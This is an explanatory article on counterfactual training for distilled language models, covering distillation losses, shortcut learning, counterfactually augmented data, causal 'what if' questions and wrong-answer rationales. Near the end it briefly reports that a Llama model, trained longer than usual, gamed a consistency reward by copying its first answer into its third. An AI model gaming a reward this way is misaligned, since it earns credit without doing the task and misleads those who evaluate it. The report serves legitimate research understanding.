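# Counterfactual training for distilled language models

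## Distillation, shortcuts and counterfactual examples

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to do the work of a large one, the teacher, using training signals that the teacher supplies. The usual motive is to reduce the computing resources needed to run the model. A phone can run a student with a few hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but not a teacher hundreds of times larger.

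Counterfactual training adds altered cases, which have different correct responses, to the ordinary questions and answers used in distillation. A student model that relies on an accidental regularity in the data should get the altered cases wrong, and training then penalises those errors.

### Training signals and the standard loss

The simplest training signal is an answer from the dataset or the teacher, which the student learns to reproduce. A teacher can also write a rationale, free text that gives reasons for an answer, and the student can learn to write one too. Some students write the rationale first and then the answer. Others learn to answer and to explain as two separate tasks with a summed loss, which is called multitask training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) uses both kinds of student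 as baselines. A rationale can be a useful training target and still be wrong, so *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) treats correctness and usefulness separately. The survey also notes that a strong teacher's reasoning can exceed what a small student can learn.

Soft labels are the teacher's full output probabilities, including those for wrong answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that the ratios between these probabilities are useful because they show how the teacher generalises. For example, an image model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained by itself and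 74 when also trained on the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about them only from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

With soft labels to hand, the standard loss has two parts. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, teacher probabilities $p_T$ and student probabilities $p_S$, it is

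$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_S(y\mid x) + \alpha \sum_a p_T(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(a\mid x)}{p_S(a\mid x)}$$

The first part is the cross-entropy on the answer, which shrinks as the student puts more probability on $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's probabilities, weighted by $\alpha$. It reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher on every possible answer $a$. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) write the loss this way in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*. Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy with the soft labels instead of the KL divergence. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot affect, so the choice makes no difference to training. Many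 implementations also divide both models' raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution and gives small probabilities more influence.

If the teacher gives the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and the KL term is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. The KL term falls to zero when the student reaches 0.9. Raising the student's probability further increases the KL term but still lowers the cross-entropy.

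If a commercial teacher returns only text, the student can't be trained with the KL term. It instead uses the teacher's text as the label, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the newer on-policy methods that Song and Zheng survey, the student writes a response and the teacher provides guidance throughout it. The loss then applies to the student's own text, but it can still be the same soft-label loss.

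Neither term in the loss depends on why the student gives an answer. A student that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right option because it used the meaning of the question gets the same loss as one that does so because of some quirk in the wording.

### Shortcuts

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of commonsense reasoning, contains an item about a woman who hums to herself. The model has to pick the cause from two options, "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous". A person picks the good mood because cheerful people hum. A model can pick it because that option contains the word "a". In 106 of the 500 COPA training items, "a" appears in only one option, and that option is correct in 57.5% of those items.

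The "a" is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. It gives an edge of only 7.5 points on a fifth of the items, but small edges like this add up. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that the language model RoBERTa scored 59.6% after training on the options alone, without premises such as the woman's humming. Guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa got 190 of the 500 test items right in all three of its runs. BERT, an older model trained on the complete items, scored 83.9% on these "easy" items and 71.9% on the 310 "hard" ones that remained.

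You can't see any of this in BERT's overall score of 76.5%. The test set is usually a random sample of the same collection as the training set, so it contains the same correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position, and any of these rules would succeed on a test set with the same layout. This network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners. In general, two rules that give the same output on every test item get the same score, so the test cannot be used to tell which one a model has learned,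 and more data of the same kind does not help.

Researchers commonly look for shortcuts by deleting part of the input, as with COPA. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) did this for several commonsense datasets and found that on two of them, one about arguments and one about everyday physics, models scored nearly as well on partial inputs as on whole ones. Larger models do not clearly rely less on shortcuts. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models that saw only the answer options of a multiple-choice test beat always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models tended to do better. This only suggests that they use shortcuts, since a capable model might infer from the options what the question probably was (the "abduction" of the title), which is a kind of reasoning.

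A distilled student that writes a rationale before its answer can still go straight from question to answer without using the rationale. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix this by training on rationales for wrong answers. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) describes students that pick up their teacher's habits of phrasing and stereotyped reasoning, including preferences that have little to do with the input. A loss that rewards the student for matching the teacher also rewards it for copying these habits.

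### One question, altered in three places

An edited example is a training example changed slightly so that its correct answer changes. The original and edited versions form a counterfactual pair. For the humming woman, the COPA experimenters wrote a partner item in which the woman trembles. The two options stay the same, but "She was nervous" is now correct. The option with "a" is right once and wrong once across the pair, so the word doesn't help predict the correct answer.

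Counterfactual training for distilled models goes further than rewriting the question. The humming question can serve to show where else the change can go.

A counterfactual example can change the rationale and keep the question as it is. The teacher is told that an incorrect answer is correct and writes a rationale for it, called a wrong-answer rationale. It might write that people hum to steady themselves before something they dread, so she was nervous. The student reads the question and this rationale and is trained to answer "She was nervous".

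A counterfactual edit can be made in a short passage that comes before the question. Suppose that in the original passage, a woman has just heard that she got the job, and she hums on the stairs. In the edited version, she is about to speak to four hundred people, and she hums in the wings. The question in both cases is how she feels, and the answer changes with the passage.

A counterfactual can also be made in the model's **internal activations**, the numbers each layer passes to the next, while the text stays the same. An experimenter can run the model on the passage about the speech, save some of the activations at one layer, then run it on the passage about the job and overwrite the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If those activations encode the woman's mood, the answer should become "nervous" even though the text still describes good news. In distillation, the experimenter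 makes matching swaps in the teacher and the student, and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's output.

Editing the passage changes which answer is correct, whereas a rationale for a wrong answer leaves that answer false, and the student has to give it anyway. The student then practises following a rationale, and it could become very good at that without learning anything about the subject of the question, such as why people hum.

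"Counterfactual explanation" has two meanings in the literature. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a rationale that leads to a wrong answer. Hamman and colleagues use it for an input edited just enough to flip a model's prediction, as when "I loved the movie" becomes "I hated the movie". Formally, their counterfactual is the input $x'$ closest to $x$ for which the teacher's prediction switches. Because this definition uses the teacher's predictions rather than the correct answers, an edit can flip the prediction without changing the correct answer when the teacher is mistaken.

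"Faithful" has the same problem. Hamman and colleagues call distillation faithful when the student's decision boundary (the set of inputs at which a model is equally inclined to two answers) lies close to the teacher's. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how much a model's answer depends on the rationale it gives. The second sense is the one that matters for rationales, and "agreement with the teacher" is a clearer name for the first.

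### The claim, and four results that can pass for proof of it

Hendriks and colleagues, who compare counterfactual with multitask training, want a student model to learn underlying concepts and logic instead of memorising answers or exploiting correlations. They say good data and an effective training method should make this possible. They present counterfactual training as one such method, intended partly to make the student robust to misleading explanations, but leave testing it on unseen tasks to future work.

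For the humming question, learning the concept would mean that the student changes its answer when the woman's state changes, but not when only the wording does. Papers seldom measure exactly that. Instead, they report one or more of accuracy, faithfulness, agreement with the teacher, and out-of-domain performance.

Accuracy is the share of questions the student gets right, and the scoring depends on the type of question. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, with five options per question. One question asks what a person driving a car needs even to begin; the options include "keys", but the official answer is "sight". Yes/no questions can require several steps of reasoning, as in "Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries?" When the student answers from a passage, either in its own words or by copying from the text, two scores are standard. Exact match is the share of answers identical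 to the reference. F1 is the average word overlap between the answers and their references. For one answer it equals $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the student's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the student's answer. If the reference is "good mood" and the student writes "very good mood", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.8.

Overall accuracy can fall even when a model stops benefiting from a shortcut. When BERT trained on COPA with the mirrored items added, its overall score fell from 76.5% to 74.5%, but the 12-point gap between easy and hard items nearly disappeared (74.7% and 74.4%). The mirrored set is also twice as large as the original. When trained on only half of it, BERT scored 72.8% on the hard items, compared with 71.9% originally, a difference within the noise. Balancing the data clearly removed the benefit of the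 shortcut, but much of the improvement on hard items may come from the extra data.

Researchers estimate faithfulness either by measuring how much the rationale helps a second model predict the student's answer, which gives a simulatability score, or by corrupting the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. Faithfulness does not necessarily rise with accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that their larger students were more accurate but less faithful. A student can also be fully faithful to a poor rationale.

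Agreement with the teacher is usually measured as the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) shows that agreement can be high because both models are accurate, even if no knowledge has passed between them. For example, if three models trained independently score 55%, 75% and 95%, the weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model would look like the better copy of the strongest, though neither was trained to copy it. The paper proposes, as a control, distilling a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If this student agrees with the first teacher as often as the real student does, the agreement comes from the real student and the teacher both being accurate. In the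 paper's image experiments, when teacher and student had the same architecture, more distillation data raised agreement and lowered test accuracy.

Language models can also match their teacher more closely without performing better. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest students by up to 10% on average. But on all six arithmetic datasets, a student's performance correlated negatively with its agreement with the teacher, from −0.09 to −0.63, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. A counterfactual method that brings a student closer to its teacher therefore does not necessarily improve its performance on the task, let alone teach it the teacher's reasoning.

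An out-of-domain test uses a dataset from a different source than the training data, and it is the closest test of the claim. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to guess from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. However, an out-of-domain test can miss a shortcut or wrongly suggest one. Two question sets written by similar people under similar instructions may share a shortcut, so a student that depends on it keeps its score. A student with no shortcut may lose points because the new questions are harder or cover things it never learned.

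## Why edited examples should weaken a shortcut, and when they fail to

Suppose 100 yes/no questions in a training set contain the word "ever", and the answer to 90 of them is "yes". A model can get 90% of these questions right from the word alone. Now someone edits each question so that its answer flips but "ever" stays. The 90 "yes" questions produce 90 new ones with the answer "no", and the 10 "no" questions produce 10 with the answer "yes". Across all 200 examples, "ever" appears with each answer 100 times, so the word alone no longer predicts the answer.

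In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) turned this idea into a way of collecting data. They paid crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. A worker who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to change the word "horror", so it appears in both versions. Simple word-counting models trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a strong sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a strong sign of a positive one. Neither word was a strong sign when the models were trained on the originals and revisions together.

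Their second task, natural language inference, gives a cleaner check. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. But a network that saw only hypotheses from SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, got 60.2% right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. After training on an equally large set in which four-fifths of the pairs were edits, it got 44.0%. Always choosing the most common label gets 34.7%, so the edits removed most of the shortcut's advantage over that baseline.

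Crowdworkers supplied the edits and labels here, and none of the studies in this section uses a teacher-student pair. The counting argument still applies to distillation because it concerns the training examples, regardless of their source.

### What the count takes for granted

Say a quality filter throws out half of the edits, 45 of the 90 and 5 of the 10. "Ever" now goes with "yes" in 90 originals and 5 edits, which is 95 of 150 cases, or 63%. The filter treated both kinds of edit alike and still left a shortcut, because each discarded edit leaves an original with nothing to balance it. In general, if a share $p$ of the originals have the answer "yes" and the filter keeps a fraction $k$ of the edits, the word goes with "yes" in a share

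$$\frac{p + k(1-p)}{1+k}$$

of the cases. This equals one half only if $k = 1$ or the word was balanced to begin with. The remedy is to throw out the original along with its failed edit. That leaves 50 originals (45 "yes", 5 "no") and 50 edits (45 "no", 5 "yes"), and the split is even again. Kaushik and colleagues did this. They rejected about 2% of the revised reviews, and when an original had no acceptable revision they dropped it too, which cost them 60 of 2,500 reviews. On the inference data they discarded about 9%.

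The new answers also have to be right, which matters more in distillation, where a large model may write the edits, as in CATfOOD, or supply the targets for both versions, as in COFFEQA. If the teacher has learned the "ever" shortcut and wrongly answers "yes" to 18 of the 90 questions whose answer should now be "no", the word goes with "yes" in 118 of 200 cases. The teacher then passes on to the student part of the shortcut that the edits were supposed to remove.

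Edits must also leave no traces that let a model tell them from the originals. Among the originals, the answer to a question containing "ever" is still "yes" nine times out of ten, and among the edits it is "no" nine times out of ten. A model that could tell the two kinds apart could still use the word to predict the answer in both. Kaushik and colleagues tested for such traces by training models to separate original from revised text. BERT classified 77.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model could identify edited questions with that accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to the answer, it could answer "yes" when a question with "ever" looked original and "no" when it looked edited. It would be right about 72% of the time. On the inference pairs, BERT did no better than guessing, give or take three points, so this is less of a concern there.

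All of this assumes that the originals stay in the training set. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) works out what editing has to achieve if the edits form a separate dataset. The paper starts with how correlations between words and labels arise. If a question writer habitually discards a proportion $r$ of the "no" questions that contain a certain word, then "yes" is the answer to a share $1/(2-r)$ of the finished questions containing that word. The share reaches 90% if the writer discards about 89% of those "no" questions, and it stays at 90% however many more questions the same writer produces.

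If every edit flips the answer, the edited set by itself has the opposite bias, with "ever" going with "no" 90% of the time. Flipping half of the "yes" answers and half of the "no" answers makes the edited set balanced. Gardner and colleagues compared two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, for the median word, 43% of the edits containing it changed the answer, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer better than chance would explain. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. But flipping half the answers is the wrong policy for someone who keeps the originals, because "ever" would still go with "yes" in 140 of the 200 combined cases.

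Gardner and colleagues also define a shortcut more strictly. They argue that in a real test of language understanding no single word should predict the label, not even "amazing" in a film review, because "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated. Kaushik and colleagues accepted a model that relied on "excellent" and "awful". I think this looser standard is more practical for a system that only has to sort reviews, but a student that is supposed to have learned concepts should be able to handle sarcasm.

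### Against the same amount of ordinary data

As with the mirrored COPA items, some of the benefit of edits may come from the extra data, so the fair comparison is with an unedited set of the same size. Kaushik and colleagues made that comparison for reviews, and the model trained with edits did better outside film reviews. BERT trained on 3,400 originals and revisions scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, against 80.0% for BERT trained on 3,400 originals. On Yelp the scores were 89.4% and 85.3%, and on Twitter 82.9% and 79.3%. On ordinary film reviews, the model trained with edits scored 1.7 points lower. Kaushik and colleagues did not test their inference models on a different dataset.

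For question answering, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had crowdworkers edit BoolQ questions by adding or removing up to four terms. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ dropped by 15% on edited questions that people found no harder than the originals. The paper then compares training sets that cost the same to build. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, the money for 1,500 new questions also buys 750 new questions with three edits each, or 3,000 questions in all. When edits cost as much as new questions, including them made no difference on two of the three test sets. When edits cost 60% as much, training sets that included them gave 9% higher accuracy on experts' edits of BoolQ questions and 4.5% higher accuracy on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. The MultiRC gain amounts to about a dozen answers, because that test had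 only 260 questions.

So each edited question was about as useful as a new one, and the advantage of editing was its lower cost. The authors paid $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost $0.60. Kaushik and colleagues had paid $0.65 for each revision.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares edited examples with the same number of ordinary ones on natural language inference. RoBERTa was trained on one of three sets: the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues (1,700 originals with their edits), 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or the 1,700 originals alone. The out-of-domain test was MNLI, which has the same task but takes its premises from ten different sources of text. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the resulting set did no better than the 8,300 ordinary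 pairs.

Training on edited examples hurt performance on one challenge set, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the right answer, but it contains "not", a word associated with contradiction in SNLI. The model trained on edits did worse on this set than either of the other models, including the one trained on a fifth as much data.

Edited examples may fail to help partly because each one repeats most of the original sentence, so a set of edits contains less varied language. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 different four-word sequences in the ordinary set and 42,500 in the edited one. They also assumed, based on earlier work, that editing a pair takes about as long as writing one, and concluded that there was no obvious value in paying crowdworkers for edits as training data. Using a large model to write the edits lowers the price,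 but the edits still repeat most of the original.

### A reason that nobody edits looks like a shortcut

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem. For example, the premise might be that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children near her are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis turns entailment into contradiction. The word "two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so by the same count that ruled out "ever" as a predictor, "two" no longer predicts the label.

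But "two" does matter. If the hypothesis mentions three children, it is false again, and a model that has learned from the first pair to rely only on the verb will miss this. The count does not distinguish an irrelevant word from a relevant one that the editor left unchanged, and editors leave a lot unchanged. When Kaushik and colleagues had two workers revise the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that either changed.

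Joshi and He show the effect in a small linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each example has two features that really go with the label and one spurious feature whose link to the label may vanish in new data. Each feature equals $y$ times its mean ($\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ or $\mu_s$) plus random noise. With the noise variance set to 1, least-squares regression gives the three features weights in these proportions:

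$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no edits:}\quad & (\mu_1,\ \mu_2,\ \mu_s)\\
\text{edits to both real features:}\quad & (\mu_1,\ \mu_2,\ 0)\\
\text{edits to the first only:}\quad & (\mu_1,\ 0,\ 0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle row shows the hoped-for result. In the last row, the edits have stopped the model from using the shortcut but also from using a real feature, and Joshi and He prove that this can be worse than not editing. For example, suppose the two real features together are as strong as the spurious one ($\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 = \mu_s^2 = 1$), and measure error as the average squared gap from the ideal model's output once the spurious feature has become random. Without edits, the error is 0.17. Editing raises it to 0.30 if the edited feature carries a quarter of the real signal, but lowers it to 0.03 if that feature carries nine-tenths.

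To test whether real models behave this way, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, half originals and half edits, and the baseline used 1,400 ordinary pairs. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Type of edit in training | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
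| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Models trained on word swaps or insertions beat the baseline on the type of edit they were trained on and fell below it on the others. The insertion model lost 14 points on negation. The model trained on phrase replacement did better on other types, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

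The question-answering results are milder. On BoolQ, training on negation edits lowered accuracy by only two or three points on word swaps and phrase replacements, which is hardly more than the variation between runs. Training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit, by almost 10 points on questions with changed quantities. Only 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edits, though, so the model could still learn from the ordinary questions whatever the edits left out. On MultiRC, training on edited BoolQ data did about as well as training on ordinary data at around 1,000 examples, but the F1 score fell as the edited set grew.

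Two of their other findings matter for distillation. First, edits helped BERT very slightly on MNLI (60.2% against 59.7%) but hurt RoBERTa, which had more pretraining (70.0% against 73.8%). Narrow edits can do more harm to a model that has already learned many relevant features from ordinary text, so the 2019 results may not carry over to students that start from much stronger pretrained models. Second, the editing itself strengthened a shortcut, which explains the trouble with "not". Contradiction was already the most common label among SNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, and the edited data made the imbalance worse because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On pairs where a negation did not signal contradiction, models trained on edits scored 55.7%, while those trained on ordinary pairs scored 63.3%.

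### Replies: better edits, fewer edits, a further objective

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, the original group (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) had already looked for evidence that editors find the words that matter. They reasoned that scrambling those words in the training data should hurt a model everywhere, while scrambling the rest should make it rely more on the real reasons and help on new data. Their results with film reviews supported this. When they replaced the words people had marked as decisive with random ones, a simple classifier lost about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. When they replaced the other words, it lost about 10% on film reviews but gained 1.5% on Yelp. On inference, scrambling the other words also hurt performance on new data, but by 2.3 to 5.5%, compared with 21.3 to 31.5% for the marked words. This supports the view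 that people can identify words that matter, but it does not answer Joshi and He, who accept that the edited features are real and object that they are not the only ones.

Their paper also gives a reason why models use shortcuts when better features are available. In a linear model where only one feature causes the label, a second feature that is merely correlated with the first gets no weight, provided the first is measured without error. If the first is measured with noise, some of its weight moves to the second. A network that represents a sentence's meaning imprecisely is in a similar position. A small student's representation may well be less precise than its teacher's, though nobody in this line of work tested that.

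One fix is to loosen the edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews so that they still resembled the originals but differed by more than a word or two. In some settings these rewrites worked better than the human edits, both on film reviews and elsewhere. But a freer rewrite is more likely to drop the cue word, which then no longer appears equally often under each label. The paper tested only sentiment, where the earlier edits had also worked.

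Another option is to use fewer edits. In *CREST* (2023), which also generates edits automatically, adding checked edits equal to 4% of the film-review data improved results on every out-of-domain set and helped more than human edits did. At 85%, out-of-domain results began to fall. That fits Joshi and He's account, since a few edits can weaken a shortcut while the model still learns other useful features from the ordinary examples. But accuracy rose again when the whole training set had edits, which *CREST* attributes to a well-chosen weight on the edited examples in the loss. The right number of edits therefore seems to depend on how they are used in training.

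Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, kept the edits and changed the loss. They call the problem "myopia". Their starting point is that the originals and the edits fail in different ways. Take two real features and one spurious one, all equally strong, and compare each model's weights with the ideal ones by the cosine of the angle between them (1 is a perfect match). Weights learned from the originals score 0.82, and weights learned from edits to one real feature score 0.71. The average of the two scores 0.87. To exploit this, they add two terms to the usual prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_P$:

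$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{IRM} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{OCD}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{IRM}$ comes from invariant risk minimisation. It treats originals and edits as two separate environments and measures whether scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in each. The penalty is zero when rescaling would not help in either, which favours features that work equally well in both. $\mathcal{L}_{OCD}$ is computed on each pair of an original and its edit. The model turns each sentence into a vector, and only the part along the classifier's label direction affects the prediction. The penalty is the squared distance between the remaining parts of the two vectors, so it pushes the model to represent the two sentences alike in everything except the label.

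With human edits, average out-of-domain accuracy for RoBERTa rose from 91.6% to 93.0% on sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% on inference. The gains are modest but appear for every model tried. The largest gain, 5.9 points, came on a set of automatic edits that had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.3% (originals only) to 81.6%. The extra terms raised it to 87.5%, which is still lower than without the edits.

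One of their examples shows myopia in practice. A critic writes of a film that "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on originals was 99% sure that this was praise. When trained on edits, it leaned slightly towards a bad review, and with the two extra terms it was 78% sure of praise. Editors who change as little as possible swap words like "predictable" and seldom touch a construction like "but", so the model gets little training on it. The theory's stated weaknesses include the assumption that features don't interact, and "but" is a case where they do.

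### From edited text to "what if" questions

More recent work leaves the text unchanged and asks a hypothetical question about it. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle about a party. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies, and Bill is happy if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10 himself. The first question is whether Dave is happy when Anna gets 5, Bill 7 and Dave 3, and the answer is yes. The second is whether Dave would still be happy if Anna were unhappy regardless of the candy, and the answer is no. Anna's happiness was therefore necessary for Dave's, and a model has to answer both questions correctly to identify this.

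This is why they also measure the *necessity inconsistency rate*, the share of cases in which a model's answers to the plain and hypothetical questions together give the wrong verdict on necessity. Imagine two parties where Anna's happiness is necessary for Dave's. One model gets both questions wrong for the first party and both right for the second. Another gets the plain question wrong for the first party and the hypothetical one wrong for the second. Both models have an error rate of 50%, but the first gives the wrong verdict on necessity for one party and the second does so for both, so their necessity inconsistency rates are 50% and 100%. A matching rate covers sufficiency, which means that a cause that was absent would have brought about the effect if it had been present.

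They fine-tuned Phi-3 mini, a small language model, in three ways. The first was ordinary training on correct answers. In the second, the model wrote several answers to each question and learned to prefer the correct ones through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The third, causal consistency feedback, also uses DPO, but the model answers the plain and hypothetical questions in one dialogue, and the pair of answers is rewarded for getting necessity and sufficiency right. On the puzzle, training on only plain or only hypothetical questions reduced errors on that kind of question but did not improve the sufficiency rate, even with the number of examples held equal. Training on both kinds improved it, and consistency feedback also reduced both error rates.

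In the first method, a language model writes out an answer once the correct "yes" or "no" is known, which makes it the closest thing to a teacher here. The method doesn't use that model's own judgement or probabilities, and nobody measured whether Phi-3 came to agree with it.

Hüyük and colleagues then tested how far the gain extends on three more realistic problems: choosing a breast cancer treatment, finding faults in power lines, and answering a school maths question. The table gives average error after training as a multiple of the untrained model's error, so a value above 1 means training increased the error. Ranges cover ordinary training and DPO.

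| Cause and effect tested | Plain questions only | Plain and hypothetical | Consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.82–0.86 | 0.42–0.53 | 0.48 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.35–1.75 | 1.17–1.62 | 2.04 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.60–0.71 | 0.53–0.66 | 0.64 |
| A→C, after training on A→B and B→C | 0.79–0.86 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.69 |
| B→C, after training on A→C and A→B | 0.67–0.70 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.57 |
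| A→B, after training on A→C and B→C | 0.83 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.77 |

Hypothetical questions helped most on the relation used in training, and they also clearly helped when the student had to chain two relations it had practised. For a new cause of the same effect, plain questions alone produced most of the improvement. For a new effect of the same cause, every kind of training made the student worse, and consistency feedback doubled the error. A student that had learned how causes work in general should not show this pattern.

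On these three problems, each method got the same number of cases, so the models trained on both kinds of question saw twice as many questions as those trained on plain ones. Some of the difference between those columns may come from the extra data, a problem Huang and colleagues had already raised about edits.

All of these methods need someone to know the right answer to the altered question. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Better Think Thrice*. Their measure, *double counterfactual consistency*, has a model answer a question, change something in it and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. If 12 loaves at $3 bring in $36, and the price goes up to $4 and back to $3, the answer should be $36 again. The model passes if its first and third answers match. Those answers don't have to be correct, so the measure separates consistency from accuracy.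 The middle answer isn't checked either, so a model that wrongly says $50 for the loaves at $4 still passes. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model worked out the hypothetical case.

Lin and colleagues tested two uses of the check on Llama, Phi and Qwen models. They sampled answers until the first and third agreed, which took about four attempts on average, and they used agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning. Both methods improved results on school maths problems with an added condition. When the problems had irrelevant details added instead, both methods helped the Llama and Phi models, but the Qwen models did worse than with no intervention, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning. Without those examples, sampling helped Qwen too. On altered programming questions, the Llama models improved and the others got worse.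 On the ordinary maths problems, the methods gave little or no improvement over simply showing the model worked examples.

The reinforcement learning used the same batches of questions as the test, without their answers, so the results give little evidence about performance on new questions. The reward also has its own shortcut, because a model can earn it by copying its first answer into the third step, whatever happened in between. One Llama model began to do this when it was trained for longer than usual. The paper recommends either stopping early or running the three steps separately, so that the model can't see its first answer when it writes the third. Running them separately takes more computing.

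## Training a student on rationales for wrong answers

A wrong-answer rationale only has to lead to a wrong answer, so nobody has to work out the correct answer to an altered question. For the question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the dataset's answer is "no", so the teacher can argue for "yes".

SCOTT, Wang and colleagues' method, uses rationales for wrong answers to make a student's answers depend more on the rationales it writes. It also tries to improve the rationales themselves, since a student is unlikely to learn to use a rationale that doesn't support the answer. In a sample of 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for yes/no questions when given the answer, 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. For example, when asked why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone, GPT-3 just restated that it can't. When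 asked why aloe material sometimes comes enclosed in petroleum-derived products, it went from plants to cells to molecules to atoms without justifying the answer.

### Making the rationale depend on the answer

The teacher in SCOTT is GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters. Its prompt contains a few sample questions with answers and human-written rationales, followed by a new question and its correct answer. The usual way to generate a rationale is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. On the strawberry question, the rationale from greedy decoding was that the back is part of the body and not a fruit, so the person would not enjoy it.

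Contrastive decoding looks for tokens that become more probable because of the answer. The teacher reads the prompt twice, once with the correct answer $a^*$ and once with a substitute $a'$, which is either an empty string or a wrong answer. For each candidate token $t$, SCOTT computes

$$G(t) = \log\frac{P(t\mid q, a^*)}{P(t\mid q, a')}$$

and then picks the token

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\,\big[\log P(t\mid q,a^*) + G(t)\big].$$

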